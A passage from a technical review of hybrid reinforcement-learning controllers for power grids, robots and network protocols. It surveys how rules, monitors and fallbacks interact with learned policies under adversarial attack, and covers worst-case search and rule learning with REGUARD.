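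These results show what the rules add to a policy. Measuring what the policy adds would require a comparison with the rules alone, which amount to a do-nothing controller. Neither rule can relieve an overload by itself, because without a policy the idle rule never acts and the restoration rule never has a changed layout to restore. Marchesini and colleagues do not report how long a do-nothing controller survives.

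In a rough comparison on the 36-substation grid, PPO without rules survived about as long as a do-nothing controller. PPO lasted 6% of a month, or about 480 steps. Chauhan and colleagues put the do-nothing controller's survival at about 24% of a contest week, which is also about 480 steps. The scenarios differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But if PPO without rules is no better than doing nothing, the idle rule may help mainly by preventing harmful actions on a healthy grid.

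Even the agents without rules had some expert help. Marchesini and colleagues ranked the switching actions by how long the grid survived after each one in simulation, and the agents in these tests could use only the top 50.

### Policies that meet an unfamiliar opponent

Van der Sar and colleagues also trained two sets of policies on the 14-substation grid from the previous section, one without an opponent and one with, and tested each set under both conditions. The table shows the average share of each 28-day episode that a controller survived.

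| Controller | Test without an opponent | Test with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Policy trained without an opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Policy trained with an opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Rule-based search over 133 actions | 100% | 9.0% |

Training against the opponent helped a little in the test with the opponent but hurt performance badly in the test without it. The rule-based search did best in both tests without training for either, because it simulates the grid in its current state and doesn't rely on past examples of similar outages.

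With an opponent, even the search kept the grid running for only about two and a half days. This opponent may be too strong to give a useful comparison. Van der Sar and colleagues report that another research group limited its own opponent to selected lines because it found that disconnecting certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to operate. The percentages don't show how close each controller came to the best possible result.

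A badly chosen rule can cancel out what a policy has learned. Policies trained against the opponent that acted whenever a line's load passed 80% survived 1.7% of the episode, slightly less than a policy that did nothing. With a threshold of 99% in both training and testing, survival rose to 7.0%.

Limiting the available actions involves a similar trade-off. When the search could use only nine actions that experts considered robust, its survival against the opponent rose from 9.0% to 9.9%. Without an opponent, the same limit cut its survival from 100% to 52%, because the nine actions leave out some that ordinary congestion requires.

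Van der Sar and colleagues also combined the best settings from their separate experiments into one controller for the grid with an opponent, then undid one change at a time.

| Version | Share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| All changes | 8.65% |
| Full list of 133 actions instead of nine | 8.37% |
| Without the rule that disconnects overloaded lines early | 8.27% |
| Without layout restoration | 7.98% |
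| Standard reward during training | 7.88% |
| Policy acts above 95% instead of 99% | 7.67% |
| Standard policy without any of the changes | 6.02% |

The activation threshold made the largest difference, and the reward, which is part of the learning method, came next. But many of the gaps are only a few tenths of a percentage point and come from five training runs per version, so the exact order is uncertain. Even with every change, the learned controller survived for slightly less time than the plain rule-based search.

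Changes to the learning method can matter as much as changes to the rules. Without an opponent, a policy that received only the line loadings completed 92.8% of episodes, compared with 78.6% for one that also received power flows, the grid's layout and the duration of overloads. This gain was as large as the gain from raising the threshold to 99%. In the combined controller, though, returning to the fuller input raised completion from 94.0% to 97.8%.

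### Larger grids and faster choices

HUGO (2024), a later agent from the group behind the N-1 search, adds another rule-based component. Its designers used a rule-based agent to find whole-grid layouts that stay safe after a contingency, and saved those that appeared most often. When the loading passes 85%, HUGO moves the grid towards one of the saved layouts, which often takes several switching actions. Van der Sar and colleagues report that, on a grid with 118 substations, average survival rose from 1,160 steps with the group's previous agent to 1,436 with HUGO. Both agents include a learned policy, so much of this 24% gain probably comes from the saved layouts.

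A more recent design uses learning to replace most of the search. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, train a neural network to predict the peak loading one step after each possible action. When the grid is in danger, the controller keeps the $K$ actions with the lowest predictions and adjusts the policy's score for each one:

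$$\text{adjusted score}(a) = \text{policy score}(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\widehat{\text{Risk}}(a),$$

where $\widehat{\text{Risk}}(a)$ is the predicted loading, and the ratio of $\beta$ to $\tau$ sets how much the prediction counts. Rule-based search minimises the same quantity, but gets it from the simulator.

| Grid and controller | Average reward | Decision time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, PPO | 106,856 | 0.009 ms |
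| 14 substations, exhaustive search | 127,823 | 0.190 ms |
| 14 substations, policy with risk prediction | 127,823 | 0.032 ms |
| 36 substations, PPO | 120,541 | 4.081 ms |
| 36 substations, exhaustive search | 158,549 | 184.199 ms |
| 36 substations, policy with risk prediction | 149,963 | 0.924 ms |

On the small grid, the new controller matched the search and was about six times faster. On the larger grid, it reached 94.6% of the search's reward and was about 200 times faster. It also clearly beat PPO on both grids, so adding risk prediction improved on ordinary training. The network learned to predict risk from simulations of actions one step ahead, so it is largely a fast approximation of the rule-based search.

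On the hardest benchmark, with 118 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy report that their controller survived up to 284% more steps than PPO. It was also about 2.5 times faster than a version of the agent that won the 2023 contest.

These three benchmarks show that the method works on grids of different sizes, but not that a trained controller can move to a new grid. The network learns a separate representation of each switching action, and a new grid has different actions. Rule-based agents have a similar problem, because engineers would have to generate a new action list to reuse the 2023 winner on another grid. A rule such as "do nothing below 95%" carries over more easily, although the best threshold may change.

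### Dividing the credit

The contest results are some evidence that learning helps. Every winner that van der Sar and colleagues describe from 2019 to 2023 had a learned component. But in one of the 2020 contests, a rule-based expert system that simulated 200 actions came second. The 2021 runner-up simulated binbinchen's 208 actions and took the best one, and used a neural network only to help decide when to alert a human operator. In 2022 the second- and third-placed agents used no learning, and the runner-up's team had tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve on their search.

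On this evidence, most of the measured gain in keeping the grid running comes from the rules and the simulated search. The best-supported benefit of learning is speed, which matters more as the safety check becomes more demanding. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, the rule-based search took about 2.8 milliseconds per action. At that rate, checking 508 actions against the loss of each of the 59 lines on the 36-substation grid (the N-1 check) would take about 83 seconds, which fits within a five-minute step. Checking all 66,918 actions would take about three hours. If a policy could reliably put a good action among its top 20, checking only those would take just over three seconds.

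None of these studies shows how much the policy's ranking contributes once a simulator checks its proposals. Suppose 50 of the 508 actions would clear an overload. A controller trying actions in random order would find one of the 50 after about ten simulations on average, so a policy with no skill could look competent, though somewhat slow. Researchers could measure the ranking's contribution by shuffling it while keeping every rule and the simulator. If scores barely changed, the ranking's main benefit would be saving time.

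Learning could still contribute more where several actions must work together. A search that looks one step ahead rejects an action that makes things slightly worse now but allows a much better layout later. The 2022 winner combined learning with a search over several future steps. Chauhan and colleagues found that PowRL often acted at the same substations in the same order during severe attacks, for example at substations 9, 13, 23 and then 16 in January. They did not test whether the order mattered, for instance by comparing these sequences with the best single action at each step.

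## What happens under attack

How well a hybrid controller withstands an attack depends on what the attacker can change and how often, how much the attacker knows about the controller, and whether the attacker adapts to the rules.

By these measures, the contest opponent from the previous section is weak. It can disconnect one line a day for four hours, and it chooses its attacks partly at random, by the same method for every controller. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, considered training an opponent to do damage but did not build one, because they would have needed reliable and varied controllers to train it against.

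A stronger attacker may know the policy's parameters, which makes the attack "white-box". A "black-box" attacker doesn't know them but can develop an attack on a substitute policy and hope it also works on the real one. An adaptive attacker develops its attack against the complete hybrid controller.

### How an attack gets past the rules

The safety proof for an action filter assumes, among other things, bounded disturbances and a correct estimate of the state. In the braking example, an attacker can break the first assumption by pouring oil on the road and the second by adding 10 metres to the distance reading. A false reading also defeats the monitor if it relies on the same sensor (see section 1).

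A false reading can also trigger the fallback when nothing is wrong. The car stays safe but stops making progress, so the attack reduces availability. An allowance for readings that are too long protects the car but makes this attack easier. Suppose the obstacle is 47 metres away. Without the allowance, the monitor requires 27.8 metres before it lets the car accelerate, so the attacker has to take more than 19.2 metres off the reading to make the car brake. With an allowance of 10 metres, the monitor requires 37.8 metres, and the attacker only has to take off a little over 9.2. If the fallback also has a minimum dwell time of 30 steps, one false reading every 30 steps can stop the policy from controlling the car almost permanently.

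### Grid controllers that repair but do not prepare

Omnes and colleagues compared agents' scores in two contests that differ mainly in whether there is an opponent. Baidu's rl_agent scored 71.21 without the opponent and 61.05 with it. An agent from the contest without an opponent dropped from 58.21 to 19.10, and a baseline that only reconnects lines dropped from 25.75 to 10.76.

They also measured how well each agent prepared for attacks. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines the opponent could attack and checked whether anything would overload before the agent could respond. Baidu's agent did best. The binbinchen agent was hardly better prepared than the reconnection baseline, but its contest score was almost five times as high, so it probably relied on repairing the damage after a line was cut.

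Activation thresholds make this more likely. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports that one of the 2019 contest winners used a threshold and that every solution since has done the same. In the earlier example, three lines each carry 60 megawatts with a limit of 80, so each is at 75% of its limit. A controller with a 90% threshold does nothing, although cutting one line would push the other two to 112.5%.

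### A learned attacker

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose reward was the controller's loss. The attacker could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from roughly a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines that would cause an immediate blackout if cut.

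The attacks targeted two contest winners from 2020: an agent from the Korean university KAIST, and Baidu's agent. The KAIST agent is scored on a scale where 0 is the score for doing nothing without an attack and 100 is the best possible. An episode lasts at most 864 steps, or three days. The paper's larger grid is labelled "IEEE 118-bus" but is only a part of that grid, with 36 substations.

| Attacker | KAIST agent, 14 substations | KAIST agent, 36 substations | Baidu agent, 36 substations |
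|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 (813 steps) | 41.2 (738 steps) | 864 steps |
| Random cuts | 19.0 (343 steps) | −67.6 (55 steps) | 104 steps |
| Random cuts that favour loaded lines | 18.9 (322 steps) | −69.7 (44 steps) | 155 steps |
| Learned | −15.4 (160 steps) | −80.8 (35 steps) | 7 steps |

On the larger grid, random cuts caused most of the damage to the KAIST agent. Baidu's agent had been the best prepared in the tests by Omnes and colleagues, but it lasted only 35 minutes under the learned attacker, compared with almost nine hours under random cuts. The first cut must have come within the first few steps, so the agent had little time to prepare.

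Keeping the controller secret would not have helped much. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker on the KAIST agent and used it against the NANYANG team's agent, which placed third in the same contest. The NANYANG agent's score fell from 2.7 to −64.9. An attacker trained on the NANYANG agent itself only lowered the score to −50.6. Training on a strong controller mattered more than training on the actual target, probably because both agents depended on the same critical lines.

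### What these agents' rules could do

All three agents were hybrids. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the KAIST agent's policy chose only substation layouts, and only when loading exceeded a threshold. A rule reconnected lines whenever they went out of service. The NANYANG agent had two policies and switched to the second if a simulation showed that the first had no good action.

*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Baidu agent's rules. The agent's policy proposes 100 actions, and a simulator tests each one a step ahead and discards any that would break the grid's operating rules. The agent then takes the remaining action that leads to the lowest peak loading. It also restores the original layout when the grid is calm.

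None of these rules checks in advance what would happen if an attacker cut a line. After a cut, the Baidu agent can use its simulator to choose the best of 100 responses, but this doesn't help if none is good enough. The reconnection rule cannot restore a line while an attacker holds it open.

Pan and colleagues did not attack any version without rules, so their results cannot show whether the rules made the attacks less or more harmful. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, cutting the number of proposals from 100 to one lowered performance to about that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody repeated that comparison under the learned attacker.

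The results also don't show how long the best possible controller could have survived, so we can't tell whether Baidu's seven steps were close to the limit or far short of it. Excluding lines whose loss is instantly fatal doesn't settle this, because other cuts may become unsurvivable only after a few steps.

### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training could have prevented some of the damage. Pan and colleagues first trained the KAIST agent for 100 epochs without attacks, then for another 100 against a fixed attacker. The table gives the agent's scores on the larger grid. The first row differs slightly from the earlier results because these figures average the lowest of three evaluations for each of three newly trained agents.

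| Attacker in training | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −76.5 (46 steps) |
| Random cuts | 42.2 | −60.2 | −85.7 (24 steps) |
| Random cuts that favour loaded lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −82.8 (39 steps) |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −39.0 (333 steps) |

Training against the learned attacker raised survival under its attacks from about four hours to 28 hours. Training on random cuts helped against random cuts but lowered the score under the learned attacker from −76.5 to −85.7, so extra training alone does not explain the gain in the bottom row.

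The test attacker did not adapt to the improved agent. Pan and colleagues left alternating rounds of attack and defence to later work, so a new attacker might have found other weaknesses. *ROAM* (2026), a study of learned defences for power grids, shows how much this can matter. A fully trained attacker worsened one performance measure by a factor of 2.6 for one defender and 1.9 for another, compared with the standard evaluation.

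The training also raised the KAIST agent's score when it was not under attack, from 41.2 to 56.3. In the tests by van der Sar and colleagues, training with an opponent had the opposite effect. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues started with an agent that could already run the grid. They found it difficult to train from a random start.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports lower rewards but less variation between runs when the opponent was active in training, and interprets the smaller variation as a sign of more robust policies. This is weak evidence, because runs can also be similar when they all do badly.

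### A shield learned from earlier attacks

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a learned monitor and a learned fallback. The attacker makes a small change to the system's physical state, such as a robot's position, at some point in an otherwise safe run. A search finds changes that later lead to a failure. The monitor learns from the resulting failed runs to recognise dangerous states, and the fallback learns to return the system to states that the monitor classifies as safe.

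They tested this shield on 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft. First they used attacks found against the original policy and counted how many the shield stopped. Then they searched for new attacks on the policy and shield together, which is closer to an adaptive attack.

| Controller | Attacks on the original policy stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
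|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopping robot, trained with PPO | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Four-car platoon | 100% | 94.7% |
| F-16 | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 100% | 100% |

For the humanoid, the shield reduced the number of unsafe states found by the second search by about 23%, although it looked very effective in the first test. Across all 20 controllers, the reduction ranged from 22.93% to 100%. The shield changed average performance by about 6%.

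Xiong and colleagues state that they give no safety guarantee. Some attacked states may be impossible for any controller to recover from, such as when a robot is already falling. The monitor was also trained only on attacks that the earlier search found, and the fallback was itself trained with reinforcement learning. For the walking robots, the size of the attack had no physical basis. The researchers increased it for each robot until random changes caused failures in every policy for that robot.

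The monitor also had the correct state throughout. These results therefore say little about an attacker who falsifies the readings.

### False readings and controllers trained for safety

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study such an attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. The attacker knows nothing about the controller's internals and has only 20 recordings of safe operation and its own simulator of the task. It can change every sensor value by a small amount at every step. The controllers were trained with a limit on expected safety cost, a kind of constraint that section 1 describes as weaker than it sounds.

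At the largest attack size, the mean cost for one simulated car rose from 0.10 to 256.62 in 300-step episodes. The cost per step is at most 1, so the car was violating its limits about 86% of the time. The attack did more damage than random changes of the same size in 12 of 15 cases, which covered five tasks at three attack sizes each.

One of the five controllers is a hybrid that applies a rule-based speed filter after a driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator. Under attack, its cost, which counts steps above 10 kilometres per hour, rose from 0.01 to 11.93 in episodes of up to 1,001 steps. The increase was far smaller than in the other tasks, but the filter may not be the reason, because the attacks on this controller were also much smaller and Fan and colleagues did not test it without the filter.

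A reward-based monitor would have missed the safety violations. The MetaDrive controller's return stayed between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack, compared with 256.5 without one. One drone's return rose as the attack grew stronger, even though the drone's violations multiplied. Total cost can also be misleading, because a crash ends the episode and stops cost from accumulating. For another drone, violations per step kept rising with attack size, but total cost eventually fell because 94% of episodes ended early.

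Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot on an indoor track by changing the data passing between its camera software and its policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five runs with random changes of the same size.

They then tested several defences, refitting the attack to each defended controller. The table shows mean safety cost per episode at one attack size.

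| Controller | Car on a circle | Drone on a circle | Drone in a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, three versions | 65.1–71.9 | 29.1–46.7 | 108.2–259.2 |
| Penalty for reacting to small changes in readings, three versions | 0.8–56.1 | 9.9–15.3 | 0.0–28.6 |

Adversarial training made the drone worse on the corridor task. On the car task, it had cut the cost under random changes from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, so a test with random noise would have made it look successful. The penalty worked better but also reduced performance. On the corridor task, the return without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one version from the column of no-attack returns because it hardly did the task.

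Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings was also unreliable, and on the corridor task it often made the attack more damaging. In another car task, driving more slowly protected better. The slower controllers, which had 7–15% lower returns, had no violations at the two smaller attack sizes. At the largest, their costs were 29–68, compared with 257 for the faster controller.

### Filtering when the true state is uncertain

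An action filter can protect against false readings if there is a known limit on how much the attacker can change them. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) builds such a filter for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from sensor data. At each step, a verification tool calculates every estimate that the network could have produced if the attacker had changed each sensor value by at most $\epsilon$. Adding the network's own maximum error gives a set $\bar S$ that must contain the true state.

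Let $V(s)$ be the reachability value from the section on proofs, which is at least 0 if state $s$ is recoverable. The filter then chooses

$$a = \begin{cases} a_\pi & \text{if } V(f(s, a_\pi, w)) \ge 0 \text{ for every } s \in \bar S,\ w \in W \\ \arg\max_{\hat a} \min_{s \in \bar S,\, w \in W} V(f(s, \hat a, w)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy keeps control only if its action is safe from every state the system might be in. Otherwise, the filter takes the action whose worst-case outcome is best.

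The proof is again by induction, but it also assumes that when the filter intervenes, the same direction of control improves safety from every possible state near the edge of the recoverable set. For example, if a taxiing aircraft might be close to the left edge of the runway but not the right, steering right is safe from every position it might be in. If it might be close to either edge, steering right could take it off the runway. The filter has to check while the system runs that the uncertainty is small enough to rule out this second case.

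Rober and colleagues simulated an aircraft that estimates its position from small camera images. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 made the aircraft leave the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on with the GUARDIAN filter. For about three metres, the set of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn. All 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the readings and disturbances also stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, within the 0.1-second control step.

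In a second experiment, a simulated vehicle measured its distance to four landmarks while an attacker shifted its estimated position towards the centre of a circular path, causing it to steer outwards. Some runs left the safe area with a standard reachability filter, which relied on the false estimate, but every run stayed inside with GUARDIAN.

### The cost of caution

Protection against false readings restricts a controller even when nobody attacks it. Suppose the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and reads a distance of 30 metres to an obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, it can drive at up to 21.9 metres per second and still stop before the obstacle. If an attacker might have added 10 metres to the reading, the limit falls to 17.9 metres per second. If the attacker might have added 20 metres, it falls to 12.6.

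A filter can reduce this drawback by calculating the possible error separately for each reading. In a one-dimensional test, sensor errors mattered much more near one boundary than near the other. GUARDIAN kept a large margin only where it was needed, whereas a filter that assumed the same maximum error everywhere stayed far from both boundaries. Another, less conservative filter broke the limit. These competing filters were designed for ordinary measurement errors, so the comparison somewhat favours GUARDIAN.

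Its proof covers systems that have one control input or split into parts with one input each. The reachability calculation has the scaling problem described earlier, so it is currently impractical for a large power grid. The method gives no guarantee against an attacker who replaces the whole camera image, since that change would exceed any useful $\epsilon$.

### Certifying a policy against false readings

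A certified bound is a proven attack size up to which no attack can cause a violation. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate one for simulated cars that estimate the positions of other vehicles from an image. Their method works as follows:

1. For a given attack size, calculate the range of positions that the network might report.
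2. Calculate the range of values that the policy might then give each action, and keep every action that could come out on top.
3. Simulate each of these actions, and repeat the first two steps in the states they lead to.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, try a larger attack. Otherwise, return the last size that passed.

Suppose the policy's value for braking could be from 4 to 6, for holding speed from 5 to 7, and for accelerating from 2 to 4.5. The attacker cannot make the car accelerate, because accelerating is worth at most 4.5 and holding speed is always worth at least 5, so the method only has to follow braking and holding speed. Three possible actions at each of 15 steps would give more than 14 million paths. In the 15-step tests, the method explored less than a hundred-thousandth of the full tree.

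The certificate applies to one known starting state and needs a simulator that predicts the result of each action exactly. It covers at most 15 steps in these tests, so a car could be certified even if a crash at step 16 is already unavoidable. The recoverable set excludes such states.

The true limit may be higher than the certified one, because the calculated ranges can include values that no attack could produce. A certified limit of zero therefore does not prove that a successful attack exists, but it may lead a designer to make the policy more cautious than necessary.

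Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced useful certificates. Wu and colleagues got better results from training that used the calculated ranges directly. Their best compromise penalised both unstable action values and unstable position estimates, and it achieved good certificates and high reward in all three driving scenarios. Some other methods gave better certificates in one scenario but did relatively poorly in another.

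### When rules improve the worst case

Rules can improve the worst case under attack only if the monitor still gets usable information, the attack stays within the assumed bound, and the fallback works in the state the attack has produced.

The monitor needs a sensor that the attacker does not control, or a reliable limit on how far the attacker can change the reading. In the MetaDrive task, for example, a speed limiter with its own wheel sensor could prevent speeding even if the policy received false data. A second sensor adds less if its signal passes through the same compromised software. The attack on the physical robot took place in software, after the camera had captured the image.

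Designers should set the bound by what an attacker can do, because the record of past faults may not contain anything similar. If a grid is guaranteed to survive the loss of any one line, an attacker can get outside that guarantee by cutting a second line before the first is repaired. For example, if repairs take six hours and the attacker cuts a line every four, two lines will be out together for part of the time.

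Tests of the fallback have to start from states reached under attack, with the attack still in progress. If an attacker can trigger a fallback that fails, the worst case is worse with the rule than with the policy alone.

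## Searching for worst cases and writing rules from them

Pan and colleagues' attacks on grid controllers did not show whether a better controller would have survived. A search can show this if it also runs a reference controller in every scenario and maximises the difference between the two. Engineers can then compare what the two controllers did and write rules from the differences.

### Why a low score is a poor guide

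Suppose a learned policy sends data over three network links, with a hand-written controller as the reference. The table gives their throughput in megabits per second.

| Link | Learned policy | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost dead | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fast and steady | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Fast, with brief drops | 20 | 80 | 60 |

A search for the policy's lowest score returns the first link, where no controller could do much better. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in mazes, where an adversary that minimises an agent's reward can put the goal out of reach. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network adversary could cut throughput to zero, which would reveal nothing about the protocol.

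Maximising the difference returns the third link, where the failure is avoidable. This difference is the policy's regret, and the search solves

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \left[ J(\pi^{\text{ref}}_e, e) - J(\pi, e) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of permitted scenarios, $J$ is the expected total score, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^{\text{ref}}_e$ is the best available reference in scenario $e$.

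The scenarios this search finds depend on the reference against which the policy is compared. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent to serve as the reference. Networking already has many established heuristics, and *Genet* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) chooses training scenarios by the gap between the policy and one of them. This method overlooks scenarios in which that heuristic also does badly. Comparing the policy with the best of several heuristics makes such omissions less likely, because only one of them has to do well.

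### Searching with REGUARD

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* presents REGUARD, which searches for worst cases and automatically writes rules from them, and tests it on three learned controllers.

| Controller | Task | What the search varies | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Choosing the quality of each chunk of a video stream | Bandwidth | Best choices for the next few chunks, calculated with their bandwidth known |
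| Sage | Congestion control: deciding how fast to send data | Bandwidth, packet loss and delay | Best of the hand-written controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno |
| Park | Load balancing: assigning jobs to servers | Job sizes and arrival times | Best of three simple assignment rules |

A separate reinforcement-learning agent builds each scenario step by step and receives the regret as its reward. For Sage, each controller runs in its own copy of an emulated network, so one controller's queues cannot affect another's. REGUARD applies each link change to all copies at the same time and ends the comparison early if the copies lose synchronization.

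In the scenarios the search found, Sage scored 64% below the reference on average and Park 43% below. On normal traffic, the gaps were 1.7% and 0.3%. The paper reports Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale because it was too large for percentages to be useful. Pensieve's gap was about seven times the one that random search found.

Random search was also the strongest competing method for testing Sage, with a mean gap of 41%. Testers can therefore easily find Sage's weakness by searching at random outside normal traffic.

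### What went wrong in these scenarios

In one scenario, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. A related trace shows how such a gap can occur. When bandwidth dropped sharply, Sage cut the amount of data it allowed in transit and was slow to raise it again. After the longest drop ended, BBR allowed more than 1,000 packets in transit within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to allow more than 100.

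Park had a different weakness. It sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% on normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle on 98% of steps. A rule that estimates which server will finish first sent 81% of the jobs to fast servers.

Pensieve kept requesting high-quality video when bandwidth was scarce. In the most extreme case, it chose 4,300 kilobits per second and the reference chose 300, over a link that carried only 1 kilobit per second. If a chunk holds four seconds of video, Pensieve's choice takes almost five hours to download and the reference's takes 20 minutes. The regret is enormous, but no viewer would wait even 20 minutes for four seconds of video. Maximising regret can therefore still favour nearly hopeless scenarios if the penalty for delay has no upper limit. A minimum bandwidth in the definition of $\mathcal{E}$ would exclude them.

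Pensieve's reference also uses future bandwidth, which no real controller can observe, so part of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that unavoidable regret can stall learning. The search keeps returning scenarios whose regret cannot fall any further, even though the policy could still improve in others.

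This doesn't mean that hand-written controllers are more robust in general. Ahmed and colleagues compared 17 controllers from the Linux kernel in pairs and found conditions where one performed clearly worse than the other in 448 of 544 tests. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to vary bandwidth against six congestion controllers. The two learned ones, Orca and Canopy, lost about 12% and 7% of their bandwidth utilisation compared with random variation, while the four hand-written ones lost 17% to 30%. Orca is a hybrid in which a learned policy periodically adjusts a conventional controller, so its rules may explain some of its robustness.

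### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD compares the policy's decisions with the reference's in the scenarios it has found. It gives each decision one of three labels:

- "Back off" if the policy was too aggressive.
- "Push harder" if the policy was too cautious.
- "Abstain" if the regret is small, the reference is not reliably better, or the right direction is unclear.

A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of sensor readings that predict these labels. Its thresholds are percentiles of the readings on normal traffic. One rule for Sage, slightly simplified, is:

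```
if packet loss is in the top 5% of normal values
   and round-trip time is in the lowest 25%
   and delivery rate is in the lowest 10%:
       push harder
```

A short round-trip time suggests that no queue has built up, so Sage has probably slowed down more than it needs to. Engineers can read and check this rule just as they would a hand-written one.

When a rule applies to Sage, REGUARD moves the policy's action by a fixed amount $\Delta$ and keeps the result within the permitted range:

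$$a = \mathrm{clip}(a_\pi \pm \Delta,\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}).$$

Pensieve and Park choose from short lists of options, so the rules exclude some options and the controller takes the remaining one that the policy ranks highest. The reference controllers do not run during operation. With the first set of rules, Sage's decisions took 50% of the available 10 milliseconds, up from 41% without rules.

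REGUARD then searches for failures again, this time testing the policy and rules together. It adds the new failures to the earlier ones and learns a complete new set of rules from all of them, because patching the old set could create contradictions and a growing list of exceptions.

### How much of the gap the rules removed

The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the performance gap in scenarios from REGUARD's own search. The developers learned the rules from training scenarios and tested them on others. They also tested the rules on scenarios from other search methods, including Genet and the method in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019). Another method, Indago, learns from a policy's training episodes to predict failures, and searches where it predicts them.

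| Controller | REGUARD's scenarios | Scenarios from other searches | Normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 85% | 75% (random), 22% (Indago) | 19% |
| Sage | 80% | 90% (Gilad and colleagues), 99% (Genet) | 33% |
| Park | 79% | 68% (Gilad and colleagues), 36% (Indago) | 36% |

The rules clearly generalise beyond one set of scenarios, but the benefit varies a lot. The 22% for Pensieve may partly reflect how mild Indago's scenarios were, since their average gap was not much larger than on normal traffic. All the searches vary the same few quantities, so the results are stronger evidence about new patterns of bandwidth or job arrivals than about kinds of change that none of the searches included.

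On normal traffic, the percentages overstate the improvement, because removing a third of Sage's 1.7% gap gains only about half a percentage point. The more useful finding is that the rules did no harm there.

The new searches are a harder test because they look for weaknesses in the protected controller. The table gives the mean gap in the scenarios each search found.

| Search against | Pensieve (log scale) | Sage | Park |
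|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without rules | 4.84 | 63.8% | 33.5% |
| Policy with first set of rules | 1.93 | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| Policy with second set | 1.22 | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Policy with third set | 1.24 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Normal traffic, for comparison | 1.09 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The first set of rules cut Sage's gap by 76% even when the search could adapt to them. By contrast, the humanoid robot's learned shield in the previous section did little against a new search. Most of Sage's improvement came in the first two rounds. The figures are averages, so a few of the remaining scenarios could be much worse.

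### Adding rules or training further

The developers compared the rules with two kinds of retraining. One fine-tuned each policy on the difficult scenarios, and the other used Genet to generate 20 rounds of increasingly difficult training. The rules gave the strongest overall protection. Retraining often worsened performance on normal traffic, raising the gap by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and about fifteenfold for Sage.

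A rule changes the policy's behaviour only in the states where it applies, whereas fine-tuning changes the network that makes every decision. But the comparison favours the rules in two ways. The fine-tuning used only difficult scenarios, so some loss of performance on normal traffic was to be expected. Sage was also fine-tuned on recordings of its own behaviour in those scenarios, while the rules drew on recordings of the better controllers.

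Chen and colleagues had more success when they continued Orca's training on a mixture of bandwidth traces, each with a 20% chance of being adversarial and an 80% chance of being ordinary.

| Test traffic | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Change in queuing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 91.7% | −6% |
| Random | 95.6% | 94.7% | +2% |
| Synthetic | 94.1% | 95.1% | +48% |
| Recorded from real networks | 83.2% | 83.9% | +2% |

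Retraining can therefore improve a difficult case without a general loss of throughput, although the longer delay on synthetic traffic is a real drawback. Chen and colleagues did not run a new search against the retrained controller, so the gain may not extend to other weaknesses. A fair test would use the same difficult and normal scenarios for both methods, let fine-tuning learn from the reference's actions as well, and then run a new search against each resulting controller.

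### What the theorem certifies

REGUARD's theorem concerns the search, not the rules. Let $R(e)$ be the policy's regret against the best controller in the reference class, and let $\tilde e$ be the scenario that the search returns. The theorem is

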